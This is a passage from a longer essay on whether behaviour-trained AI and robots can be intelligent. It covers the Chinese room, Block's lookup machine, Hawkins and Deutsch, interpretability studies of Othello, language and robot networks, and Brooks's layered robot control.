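Bishop uses Penrose's argument, John Searle's Chinese room argument about whether following rules amounts to understanding, and his own "dancing with pixies" argument. The pixies argument starts with a simple machine that Turing described, whose arm points to 12 o'clock, then 4, then 8, then 12 again, cycling through three states in a fixed order.

A car's milometer can stand in for this machine if someone counts the reading 000000 as the first state, 000001 as the second, 000002 as the third, 000003 as the first again, and so on. Turing also considered a machine that stays in the same state while its brake is on. The milometer cannot react to a brake, but someone who knows in advance when the brake will be on can write down the resulting series of states and match the readings to it. The same method works for a robot's control program over any period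 for which its inputs are known. Following the philosopher Hilary Putnam, Bishop adds that a rock would also work, because it too passes through a series of physical states.

If a robot is conscious purely because its computer passes through a certain series of states, then the milometer and the rock must be conscious too, because they pass through the same series when their states are suitably matched to the computer's. Bishop finds this absurd and concludes that running a program can't make anything conscious.

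Chalmers answered an earlier form of this argument in 1996. He said that a system runs a program only if it passes through the right states and would have passed through different ones if its inputs had been different. The milometer does not meet the second condition. Bishop has replied that events that never happened can hardly affect what a system feels during the events that did, and philosophers have not settled the matter.

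The dispute has little bearing on what a robot can do. The milometer works only for inputs known beforehand, but a robot carrying a coffee table with someone has to respond if that person stumbles, whether or not it feels anything. Bishop does think that a lack of understanding limits performance, and he cites XiaoIce, a Microsoft chatbot whose conversations had stayed at an average of 23 turns for several years. But XiaoIce is only one product, and it relied partly on databases of stored responses. A different program could do better, and that wouldn't show whether either program understands anything.

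## The argument that symbolic and learning-based AI are both behaviourist

Bishop's claim that a program could hold a conversation without understanding it comes from the philosopher John Searle, who attributed the opposite view partly to behaviourism. The philosopher Ned Block, the engineer Jeff Hawkins and David Deutsch have each accused AI researchers of a similar mistake. They disagree about what a machine needs besides the right behaviour, and only some of their arguments should concern a robot company.

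### The Chinese room

In the 1970s, Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one kind of story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't mention whether he ate it, but a program with a stored description of what happens in restaurants can answer that he didn't. Supporters of what Searle called strong AI claimed that such a program literally understands the story, and that it explains how people understand stories.

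Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagined carrying out a program by hand. He sits in a locked room with a large batch of Chinese writing, a story in Chinese and some questions about it. He can't read Chinese, so he follows English rules for which characters to hand back, identifying them only by their shapes. The rules are so good that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's, yet he understands nothing of the story. A computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

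Some AI researchers replied that the man is only part of a system, which includes the rulebook and his scraps of paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle responded that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. This response is weaker than he thought, because something can help carry out a process without sharing in the understanding that results, just as a single neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain doesn't understand Chinese. But Searle was right that anyone who credits the system with understanding needs a reason other than the quality of its answers, because the dispute is about whether good answers are enough.

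Others suggested putting the computer inside a robot. Searle replied that some of the characters he receives might then come from the robot's camera, and some he hands back might move its arms, but he wouldn't know this and would still only be matching shapes. If he is right, a program doesn't gain understanding from a body that only supplies its inputs and carries out its outputs.

Searle cites behaviourism in explaining why so many people believed that a program could have a mind. In 1950 Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine. The machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Searle calls the test "unashamedly behavioristic and operationalistic". Operationalism defines a property by the procedure for measuring it, so an operationalist would count anything that passes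 the test as intelligent, without asking whether the test could be wrong.

However, Searle's objection also applies to AI that isn't behaviourist. He denied that a program simulating every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain would understand Chinese, because a man could produce the same pattern of signals by opening and closing valves in water pipes, without understanding Chinese. He thought that understanding depends on the brain's physical and chemical powers, and that simulating a brain doesn't produce understanding, just as simulating a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet. In his view, a programmer who gave up behaviourism and found a perfect theory of what happens inside a mind would still fail if she only turned the theory into a program.

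### Block's lookup machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block argued only that behaviour, however good, is not enough to make a machine intelligent. He allowed that someone might build an intelligent machine by giving it ways to learn and solve problems.

Block began by improving the Turing test, because judges are easy to fool. ELIZA, a program of about 200 lines from the 1960s, imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. If someone typed that their father was afraid of everybody, it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. The secretary of its inventor, Joseph Weizenbaum, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Block therefore removed the judge and considered defining conversational intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies to any series of remarks. He wrote "capacity" because someone who is paralysed or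 pretending to be stupid still has it.

He then described a machine that fits this definition. Programmers list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party's replies make sense. When someone types a remark, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second line. When the person answers, it finds the conversations that begin with those three lines, and so on. Its replies always make sense, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply beforehand.

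The same trick would work for a robot. Suppose its eyes deliver a series of pictures made of black and white dots. The number of possible pictures is finite, and so is the number of possible series in a given time, so the programmers could store a sensible movement for each series. The robot would then act as intelligently as a person in every situation by looking up what to do.

Nobody could build either machine. If each remark is 30 words long and the speaker chooses from 10,000 words, there are 10,000³⁰, or 10¹²⁰, possible remarks. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Most of the remarks are gibberish, but if one in 10³⁰ made sense, there would be 10⁹⁰ of them, and that covers only a single turn. Block supposed that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation contains about a hundred sentences, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. The programmers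 could save space by storing only one reply to each remark. The possibilities would then depend only on the other person's 50 sentences, but the table would still need about 10⁷⁵⁰ entries. A robot's table would be far bigger. There are about 10³⁰¹⁰³⁰ possible pictures made of a thousand by a thousand black or white dots, and the robot sees many pictures a minute.

This did not trouble Block, because he was attacking a definition, and a definition of intelligence fails if an unintelligent thing could satisfy it in any logically possible world. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processes that produce it, a doctrine he called psychologism. The doctrine does not require a machine to work as people do. If friendly Martians wrote good books and turned out to process information quite differently from humans, Block would still call them intelligent. He considered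 the lookup machine unintelligent because its processing is so simple.

He compared it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man looks like a genius, but the intelligence belongs to the grandmasters. Similarly, nobody would credit a robot with the skill of a hidden human operator. A robot that has learned from the operator's recordings is harder to judge, because one good performance of a familiar chore doesn't show whether it is repeating what the operator did or has learned something it can use elsewhere.

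### Hawkins on prediction

In *On Intelligence* (2004), written with Sandra Blakeslee, Jeff Hawkins criticised both classical AI and neural networks for judging a system by whether it produced the right output. He argued that this mistakenly equated intelligence with behaviour. A person lying still in the dark, thinking, is intelligent despite producing no behaviour.

Hawkins argues that intelligence is the ability to predict, and that behaviour is a by-product. Suppose someone moved your front doorknob by a few centimetres while you were out. You would notice as soon as you reached for it, even though you had not consciously thought about where it would be. He inferred that the brain constantly predicts what it is about to see, hear and feel, and that understanding something means being able to make such predictions about it.

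Hawkins's criticism fitted the networks of 2004 better than it fits today's. Engineers then mostly trained networks to label inputs correctly, while language models learn by predicting the next word. But Hawkins meant that a brain predicts its own sensations, including those its movements will cause, whereas a language model predicts what a writer would put next. Similarly, a robot trained on demonstrations learns what the demonstrator would do with a mug, but the training doesn't require it to predict what the mug will do. Sutton's objection to language models is much the same. Engineers can answer it by training networks to predict the results of actions, which changes what the networks learn but still relies on learning.

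### Deutsch on explanation

Deutsch criticised AI's philosophy in his essay *Creative Blocks* (2012). In the abridged version posted by the Oxford Martin School (2012), he wrote that researchers had made no progress in six decades towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), his term for a program with all of a person's mental abilities, even though universality showed that it must be possible. In the full version, in *Aeon Magazine*, he found it ironic that psychologists had largely given up behaviourism while computer scientists still hoped to manufacture human-like thinking "on essentially behaviourist lines".

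Deutsch's complaint is partly that a programmer cannot specify in advance the outputs of a program meant to produce new explanations. She can state the correct output for every input to a temperature converter, but not for a program that explains dark matter. *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, quotes his reasoning that she could list the acceptable explanations only if she already had them, and then the program's explanation would not be new.

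He also rejects inductivism, the view that people arrive at theories by generalising from repeated experience. He had seen calendars begin the year with "19" thousands of times without exception, but was not surprised when they changed to "20", because he understood how people count years.

Deutsch's alternative comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that knowledge grows through conjecture and criticism: people guess at an explanation, look for what is wrong with it and guess again. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) applies this even to imitation. Someone who watches a neighbour cut a groove in a piece of wood and gather dry kindling has to guess what she is trying to achieve and how each action helps. This is a serious challenge to robots that learn from demonstrations, because a robot that merely reproduced the neighbour's movements would fail on a log of a different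 shape. A robot that had worked out what the groove was for could cut it somewhere else.

For Deutsch, a good explanation fits the facts and is hard to vary, meaning that its details cannot be changed without spoiling it. The Greeks explained winter by the grief of the goddess Demeter, but a different god with a different motive would have explained it equally well. The tilt of the Earth's axis is a much better explanation of the seasons, because it also implies that Australia has summer in January. *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience* (2020) treats building a system that generates such explanations as a key unsolved challenge.

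Deutsch gives no algorithm for creating explanations, and he admits that correcting the philosophy "will not, by itself, provide the answer". But he expects the answer to be short. Humans can create explanations and apes cannot, so he infers that the relevant information must lie in the few differences between their DNA, and that a single idea might be all that is missing. A commenter on the LessWrong post pointed out that if intelligence needs four ingredients and apes have three, the fourth may be small, but an engineer who starts without an ape's brain needs all four.

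The post also argues that Deutsch ignores Ray Solomonoff's mathematical theory of induction from the 1960s. Solomonoff considered every program that could have produced the observations so far. He gave a program *L* binary digits long a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra digit halves the weight. Each program's prediction of what comes next counts in proportion to its weight. Given the years 1900 to 1999 in order, the rule "add one" predicts 2000. A rule that returns to 1900 fits equally well but takes longer to state, so it gets less weight. Generalising in this way does not require assuming that whatever has always happened will keep happening.

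Deutsch objects in his 2019 essay that adjusting the probabilities of hypotheses cannot produce new ones. Solomonoff's method avoids this problem in principle because it starts with every hypothesis a computer could express. But no computer can carry out the method in full. A real machine has to pick a few promising hypotheses from an astronomical number, and neither Deutsch nor Solomonoff explains how. The disagreement is therefore about whether engineers can find a good way to search or first need a new idea about creativity.

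Popper's philosophy may not escape the problem of induction. The Conscious Entities blog post *Why no AGI?* (2015) suggests that Popper only postponed it. If a household robot tries and fails to refute the theory that a shelf will hold a pan, it still needs a reason to rely on the shelf tomorrow.

### The argument they share

None of these writers gives the whole case against both branches of AI, but their complaints fit together like this:

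1. Intelligence consists in inner processes, such as understanding, predicting or explaining, and behaviour is one of their effects.
2. Processes that are not intelligent could produce the same behaviour.
3. So the right behaviour does not make a system intelligent.
4. Symbolic and learning-based AI both aim at the right behaviour, without an adequate theory of the processes that should produce it.
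5. Research that aims only at behaviour will produce the right processes only by luck.
6. So researchers should not expect either branch to produce intelligence, at any scale, without a new framework.

Searle and Block mainly defend the second premise, and Hawkins and Deutsch the fourth. The conclusion also depends heavily on the fifth, which gets much less attention. Block's machine shows that a lookup table could in principle produce perfect behaviour, but not that researchers who aim at behaviour are likely to end up with one.

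The fourth premise is also ambiguous. AI researchers could be behaviourists in what they count as success, in how they think the mind works, or in how they build their systems. An engineer who scores a robot by counting the shirts it folds uses behaviour only to judge success.

### Symbolic AI on trial

The charge of behaviourism fits symbolic AI poorly. Its researchers did announce success when a program proved a theorem or won a game, and Deutsch can fairly object that they had decided beforehand what the program should do. But they also cared how the program worked. Newell and Simon wanted their General Problem Solver to match a person's reasoning as well as his answer, so they asked a student to think aloud while he worked on a logic problem and compared his remarks step by step with a record of what the program had done.

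They also held that an intelligent system must prevent the number of possibilities it searches from exploding. When supporters of the Turing test proposed adding this condition to their definition, Block pointed out that it concerns what happens inside the machine, so anyone who adds it has given up behaviourism.

As a theory of the mind, symbolic AI opposed behaviourism. Shakey's builders wrote its planning rules themselves instead of training it by reward, so no history of rewards explains its plan to use a ramp. The charge of behaviourism therefore applies only to how some symbolic AI researchers judged success, and only partly to Newell and Simon.

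### Learning from imitation and reward

The charge is stronger against learning-based AI, especially as a description of how engineers build it. Suppose a robot trained by reinforcement learning is equally likely to pick up a mug by the handle or the rim. It tries the handle, lifts the mug and receives a reward, and the program raises the probability of choosing the handle from 50% to, say, 55%. Skinner's rat learned to press its lever in much the same way. The psychologist Edward Thorndike had earlier seen this pattern in cats escaping from boxes, and called it the law of effect.

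Learning by imitation is less like animal training. When the one-connection network learned how hard to grip a cup, the program had the right answer and calculated which way to adjust the connection, so the network did not have to find the right grip by chance and then be rewarded for it. An animal trainer cannot calculate how each connection in a rat's brain should change. But engineers who train robots by imitation still define success by behaviour, because they adjust the network until its movements match a person's.

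Training specifies what a network should do on the examples but not how it should do it, so the trained network may or may not work as a behaviourist would expect. A robot that maps the current camera picture straight to a movement looks like a bundle of stimuli and responses, and it has the expected weaknesses. For example, it can't tell whether it has already salted the soup, because salted soup looks the same as unsalted soup. Engineers can give it a memory, which is an ordinary design change, not a new framework. The network between the camera and the motors may also come to represent things that nobody specified, which researchers can discover only by looking inside it.

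Deutsch argues in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* that an AGI must be able to choose its own goals, so the technique of defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it "will have to be dropped". He says chess programs have improved because programmers confined them ever more narrowly to lines of play likely to reach a fixed goal, whereas a person can decide to stop playing, or to go for an interesting position rather than a win.

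Evolution is the best counterexample. Natural selection can favour bodies and brains only for what they cause organisms to do, yet it produced creatures that predict, understand and explain. Deutsch says that human brains evolved under pressure to preserve useful cultural knowledge, and that the ability to invent was a by-product. He also considers evolving AGIs from ape-like programs in a simulated world, and objects that this would cause terrible suffering, not that it could not work. In *Creative Blocks* he does argue that evolving a program to pass the Turing test would be difficult in practice, because the judges would already need the ability the program is meant to acquire. Human judges have it, but they are slow, and he sees no reason to think that a program that fools them for longer is closer to being a person.

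The fifth premise is too strong as a general rule, because evolution selected for behaviour and produced the right inner processes at least once. Training on robot demonstrations may not do the same, since evolution could redesign the learner and had far more trials.

### Bugallo's defence of behaviourism

Mehdi Bugallo accepts that today's AI is behaviourist and thinks this is why it works. In *Cognitivism prevents us from understanding artificial intelligence* (2026), a short essay in the journal *AI & Society*, he argues that cognitivism, the leading school in psychology, is wrong, and that behaviourism is the framework that lets us understand the new AI systems. The Association for Behavior Analysis International recommended the essay on its blog, though a society of behaviour analysts is likely to favour this view.

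The argument from AI's success is that deep learning relies on simple association, and its behaviour has become complicated as networks and training data have grown. Behaviourists lost much of their influence after the linguist Noam Chomsky attacked Skinner's account of language in 1959 and argued that such learning could not explain how children learn to speak. Language models now write fluent English after adjusting connection strengths to predict text, though nobody programmed grammatical rules into them. Skinner also treated thoughts as behaviour inside the body. On this view, a network's inner layers fit behaviourism because they carry out hidden behaviour, which training shapes along with the rest.

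This is a good reply to the claim that learning by association could never produce grammatical language, but it is weaker evidence about how people learn language. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion fragments of words, while a child learns to talk from perhaps a few tens of millions of words. A method that needs thousands of times more examples may not be the one children use. The comparison with the law of effect is also loose, because much of the training consists of calculated corrections, as in the cup example, rather than rewards for successful actions.

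Calling the inner layers "hidden behaviour" also makes behaviourism harder to refute. If any process inside a system counts as behaviour, a network that plans, predicts or stores a map of the kitchen confirms the theory just as well as one that does none of these things. Bugallo may be right that the training is behaviourist, but an engineer trying to find out why a robot keeps opening the wrong cupboard needs to know which of these things its network does, and the term "hidden behaviour" does not distinguish between them.

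### What good behaviour can show

People who reject behaviourism can still treat behaviour as evidence of a mind. Searle, for example, agreed that if a robot behaved like a person over a wide range of situations, it would be rational to suppose that it had a mind until someone learned otherwise. He would drop that supposition if he learned that a program produced the behaviour. Other critics need not drop it, because they do not share his view that programs are the wrong kind of thing to produce a mind.

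Deutsch has made a similar concession. In 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked him about a future model that reconciled quantum theory with gravity and could explain why it chose that problem and how it solved it. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence, even though he maintains that nobody can test for it as they test ordinary software. The solution and the explanation would both be outputs. Deutsch seems to mean that no fixed test defines intelligence, which is compatible with recognising it from what a system does.

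The strength of the evidence depends on which other mechanisms could have produced the behaviour. A network with a trillion parameters stores roughly 10¹³ bits, so it can't contain a table with 10⁹⁰ entries, let alone 10⁷⁵⁰. If it answers unpredictable questions sensibly for an hour, it must be working out many of its replies from patterns that cover more cases than it has stored. The physical impossibility of Block's table therefore matters to engineers, although it does not answer his objection to the definition.

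But it doesn't follow that the machine understands anything. Block suggested that a much smaller table combined with tricks like ELIZA's could imitate a real person, since real people get bored, misread questions and ramble about themselves. A short test might not distinguish such a program from an intelligent one. Robot tests have a similar problem. If a company tests its robot at the same sink and with the same plates it used for training, stored movements might be enough to pass. Testing the robot in a strange kitchen with unfamiliar pans rules out more of these shortcuts, and a week of different chores rules out still more.

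A forecast of what machines will be able to do should include machines that only behave intelligently. An employer who wants dinner cooked does not need the cook to understand in Searle's sense. Searle assumed that his Chinese answers were perfect, and Block assumed that his machine never gave a foolish reply. Neither thought experiment therefore gives a reason to expect robots to fail at any task, and someone could accept both and still expect robot butlers within ten years.

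Hawkins and Deutsch predict that a robot that can't foresee the results of its movements will spill things in unfamiliar situations, and that one that can't create explanations will be helpless when none of its training applies. These predictions could be a reason to forecast human-level robots later, but only if robots fail in these ways and more training doesn't help. Deutsch also requires more than a human-level robot needs. He would not call a machine an AGI unless it could refuse its task and choose another, but a robot butler might learn every chore in the house without that ability.

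## What is found inside trained networks

A robot that reliably puts mugs away might have stored which movement goes with which camera image, or its network might represent the positions of the mug, the shelf and the robot's hand. To find out which, researchers have to examine the network while it runs. Most have studied networks trained on board games and text, and experiments on robots are recent.

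### Probes and interventions

As a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers, called its activity. To find out whether these numbers contain the position of a mug, a researcher can train a second, much smaller program, called a probe:

1. Record one layer's activity while the network processes several thousand pictures, and note whether the mug is on the left or the right in each.
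2. Train the probe to work out the mug's side from the recorded numbers alone, leaving the network unchanged.
3. Test the probe on new pictures.
4. Repeat all this with an untrained network, whose connection strengths are random.

The last step matters because even a network with random connections preserves some information about the picture, and a powerful probe might compute the mug's position from that information. If the probe does much better on the trained network, training has made the position easier to read.

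A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe found. Researchers can test this with an intervention. They keep the picture the same but change the network's activity until the probe reads "right" instead of "left", then let the network finish its calculation. If the arm now reaches to the right, the network was using that information to steer it.

### A network that learned Othello

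Li, Hopkins and colleagues applied both methods to the board game Othello in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. So a player needs to know the colours of the discs already on the board to tell whether a move is legal.

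Li and colleagues trained a small language model only on lists of Othello moves, such as D6 or E3, to continue each list with a legal move. The model received no information about the board, which squares were neighbours or the colours of the discs. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To test whether the model had memorised games, the researchers trained another copy without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible openings. Its error rate was only 0.02% on games that were not in its training data.

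Their probes classified each square as empty, black or white. A linear probe, which only takes a weighted sum of the network's activity, got at least 20% of squares wrong. A probe with an extra layer got only 1.7% wrong at best, against more than 25% on an untrained network. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that a linear probe also works on the same network if it classifies discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. The network predicts moves for both sides, so this is a convenient way to store the board. A probe can therefore fail because the researcher looked for the wrong variable.

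Li and colleagues picked a square and adjusted the network's activity until the probe's reading for that square changed. They had to repeat the change in several successive layers, because a later layer could otherwise restore the original state from the list of moves. They then compared the network's top choices with the legal moves on the altered board. The network made an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 if the intervention had had no effect.

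The experiment also included altered boards that no legal game could produce, and the average there was 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59. This is the most convincing result, because the network could not have recalled the answers from a remembered game and must have worked out its moves from the altered board.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the test with seven language models of different designs. They recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy, this time without training their method on labelled boards. They also found that the models had learned very similar features, so the result is not specific to one network. But Othello has exact rules and nothing is hidden from the players, whereas a kitchen has closed cupboards and pans that slip.

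### Unspoken steps in a language model

Researchers know in advance what to look for with Othello, but nobody can list everything a large language model might represent. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) uses a method that doesn't need a separate probe for each idea. The researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models they studied. For each word or word fragment in a model's vocabulary, they calculated which small change in a layer's activity would make the model more likely to produce it, either immediately or later, and averaged the result over a thousand texts. The resulting tool, which they call the Jacobian lens, can be applied to a new text to give a ranked list of words the model is disposed to produce, including some it never produces.

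In one test, researchers asked a model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The word "spider" appeared in neither the question nor the answer, but the researchers found it in the middle layers using the lens. When they replaced the activity for "spider" with the activity for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Over 50 questions that needed an unspoken step like this, such swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

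Swapping the animals took effect in earlier layers of the network than swapping the numbers directly, as one would expect if the model identifies the animal before it retrieves the number of legs. If the activity for "spider" already contained a little of "8", so that swapping the animals also swapped the numbers, both swaps should work at the same depth.

In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues replaced "France" with "China" inside the model, and its answers about the country's capital, language and continent all changed to match. Block's lookup machine stores each reply separately, so changing its entry for the capital would leave its entry for the language as it was. The single swap changed all three answers, which suggests that the model uses a shared representation of the country. However, this kind of swap succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or in 101 when applied at double strength.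 It worked best for countries and badly for number words, perhaps because the lens picks out the wrong activity for numbers or because the model handles small numbers in some other way.

Some of the model's abilities did not depend on these representations. When the researchers swapped its representation of "Spanish" for that of "French" while it processed a Spanish passage, the model said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. When they suppressed the strongest lens directions throughout the middle layers, its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, though it could still classify texts and pick answers out of them. The same network can continue a text by a fairly automatic route and use an explicit intermediate step to answer a question about it, so it may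 be a mistake to ask whether a whole network works by association or by using internal models.

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* collects responses that Anthropic invited from Dehaene, Naccache and other outside experts. In it, Neel Nanda, who leads a similar team at Google DeepMind, tries to repeat the work on a different model, Qwen 3.6 27B. The experiments on intermediate steps in other languages worked, but those on poetry and arithmetic did not, which he thinks may be due to his own errors or to a weaker model. On two-step factual questions, swapping the answer worked better than swapping the intermediate idea, so the sceptic's explanation remains possible for Qwen. Nanda suspects that his questions were too easy, and he is still persuaded that language models store intermediate results in a kind of working memory. I would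 claim only that the evidence is strong for Claude and mixed for Qwen.

The lens can also leave out relations between concepts that a robot would need. Gurnee and colleagues point out that it can list "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how the model connects them. A robot clearing a table can do little with "mug", "plate" and "on" unless its network also represents which object is on top.

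### Good predictions from a bad map

Networks can also predict well from a model of the world that is badly wrong. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained networks on turn-by-turn routes through New York. The networks almost always chose a legal next turn, and a probe could usually read the current position from their activity. But when the researchers reconstructed a street map from the networks' routes, it contained streets that do not exist, some of which would have to pass over other streets. When forced to take detours, the networks often failed to reach their destination.

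A network trained on random wandering handled detours better than one trained on the shortest routes. The Othello results show a similar pattern. When Li and colleagues trained a network on expert games instead of random ones, the probe got at least 9.4% of squares wrong. That network had also seen far fewer games, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered. Still, a network that sees only efficient routes may well learn little about the streets they avoid. Robots that copy skilled operators may have the same problem, because a good operator rarely shows them what happens after a mistake.

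Language models have gaps of this kind too. Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. A model with a consistent record of the family could answer both questions. Borazjanizadeh and McClelland (2025), in *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts*, argue that language models of the standard design rely mainly on which words occur together, and so fail to form globally consistent representations. This is too strong as a general rule, since networks of the same design formed a nearly complete representation of the Othello board. But it fits the New York networks well. A probe that finds the right position at one moment cannot show that the whole map is consistent.

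### Inside robot models

Many robot foundation models are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into motor commands. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) matched parts of these networks' activity to words and found some that corresponded to ideas such as speed and direction. By changing that activity while the robot was running, they could change how it moved without retraining the network. They did this with OpenVLA in simulation and with Physical Intelligence's π0 on a real robot arm.

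Probes have found representations of objects as well. In *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (2025), Hong Lu and colleagues could read the states of objects and of the robot's current action from most layers of OpenVLA with over 90% accuracy. But a robot may represent a scene correctly and still act wrongly. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), probes recovered the network's grounding, its connection between words and the scene, with over 99% accuracy. The paper attributes the errors to a later part of the network, which produces actions. For example, a robot could correctly represent which mug "the blue mug" refers to and still pick up the red one.

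*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) uses activation patching to look for where in two recent robot models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, instructions affect movement. For example, a researcher might run a model once with "pick up the red mug" and once with "pick up the blue mug", then copy some of the activity from the second run into the first. If the arm changes its target, the copied activity contained information about which mug to pick up. According to the paper, no earlier study had systematically examined how such models process changes in wording internally.

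Researchers still know much less about robot networks than about networks trained on Othello. The equivalent of changing a disc in an Othello network's internal record of the board would be to move a mug in a robot network's record of the table and see whether the hand goes to the new place. Making an arm move faster does not show that the network has such a record. There is also little evidence about how these networks represent contact, though a robot turning a sleeve inside out needs to represent where its gripper touches the cloth.

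Tools built around words may miss some of what a network represents. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a language model's working memory may consist of words because words are all it can produce. People also act with their bodies, so their working memory may include intended movements and spatial layouts that are hard to put into words. If so, a robot's most important representations might not appear in any list of words.

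### Human-like at which level?

Even a robot that behaved exactly like a person might work differently inside. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026) explain this in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* using neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis. Suppose a person and a robot each carry a full mug to a table. At the computational level, both solve the same problem of getting the mug there without spilling. At the algorithmic level, one might predict how the liquid will move while the other repeats a movement that worked before. At the implementational level, the person uses neurons and the robot uses chips. Matching the person's behaviour shows similarity at the computational level, but not necessarily at the other two.

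Ying and colleagues also distinguish human-level performance, which means doing a task as well as people do, from human-like performance, which includes making similar mistakes and being unsure about the same things. Many tests that claim to measure human-like performance don't compare machines with people. When 117 people answered questions from nine widely used tests, they agreed with the official answer only 69.7% of the time on average. One test asked whether a remark was supportive. People agreed with its official answers 45% of the time, less than the 50% expected from guessing, so a machine with a perfect score on that test would be behaving unlike most people.

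A robot butler needs human-level intelligence, which doesn't have to be human-like. *Symbolic Behaviour in Artificial Intelligence* argues that performance should also decide which inner processes matter, because any computation or representation that is essential for using symbols should affect what a system can do on rich tasks. The suppression experiment on Claude provides some evidence of this kind, since removing the representations damaged some abilities much more than others.

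### The behaviourist charge as a claim about mechanism

The Othello experiments show that a network trained only on outputs can contain more than associations between inputs and outputs. This refutes critics who claim otherwise, but nothing found inside a network answers the complaint that researchers judge success by behaviour or train networks by correcting outputs.

These experiments also weaken the claim that training for behaviour produces the right inner processes only by luck. Eight networks, counting the original, learned the Othello board. Training that rewards correct predictions favours this, because tracking the board is a compact way to predict legal moves in more games than any network could memorise. The New York routes show the limits of this explanation, since training does little to correct rarely used streets when a network can already predict ordinary routes from a faulty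 map.

Critics who want more than an internal model have a stronger case. Searle would say that the Othello network manipulates numbers without understanding the game, however well those numbers correspond to a board. Deutsch could point out that representing where the discs are is much less than explaining why a strategy works. Hawkins's objection is easier to test on a robot, because he wants a system that predicts the results of its own movements. If changing a robot's internal prediction that a mug will tip made the robot slow down or tighten its grip, it would be doing much of what Hawkins says behaviourist AI leaves out, even if engineers had trained it only to copy people.

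## The frameworks proposed instead, and the robots built on them

A robot trained to copy people might learn to predict the results of its own movements, but its engineers would have to look inside it to know. Some researchers instead decide in advance what an intelligent machine needs, such as reflexes, a childlike period of development or a predictive model, and build robots around it. None of these robots has come near human-level intelligence, but most had very little data or computing power, so their failure isn't strong evidence against the proposals.

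### Brooks's layered control

In the mid-1980s Brooks, then at MIT, decided that robots like Shakey and the Stanford Cart were organised in the wrong way. In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks (1991) describes their method as sense, model, plan, act. The robot sensed its surroundings, built a model of them, made a plan inside the model and only then moved. Building the model took most of the computing time, and meanwhile the world could change. The Cart was so slow that the shadows moved with the sun and confused its estimate of its position. The builders of these robots assumed that they could solve the problem for a motionless world first and a changing one later, but nobody ever extended the robots to a changing world.

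Brooks (1990), in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, proposed instead that a machine's representations must be grounded in the physical world through its own sensors and motors. He wrote that "the world is its own best model" because it is always up to date and contains every detail, so a robot can keep looking at it instead of storing a description. Like Moravec, he argued that sensing and moving are the hard part of intelligence because they took so long to evolve, and he concluded that reasoning is fairly simple once they are in place. Programs have since learned to solve olympiad mathematics problems without controlling a body, so at least that kind of reasoning can develop before sensing and moving.

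Brooks controlled his robots with what he called the subsumption architecture. The program consists of layers, each of which connects sensors to motors and produces some behaviour by itself. An engineer adds new layers without altering the old ones, and a new layer can replace some of the messages inside those below it. Allen, the first of these robots, measured distances by sonar and had three layers:

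1. **Avoid things.** The program treated every sonar echo as a push away from whatever had caused it. The push weakened with the square of the distance, so a chair one metre away pushed four times as hard as a chair two metres away. The program added up the pushes and, if the total was large enough, drove the robot in that direction. A separate reflex stopped Allen if something was right in front of it. With only this layer, Allen sat in the middle of a room until someone approached, then scurried away.
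2. **Wander.** Every ten seconds or so, this layer picked a random direction. The program combined it with the pushes from obstacles, and the result replaced the direction chosen by the first layer. The stopping reflex worked as before.
3. **Explore.** This layer used the sonar to find a distant place and chose a heading towards it, which replaced the random one. Obstacles still pushed the robot off course, so the layer checked from the turning of the wheels where Allen had actually gone, and corrected the heading.

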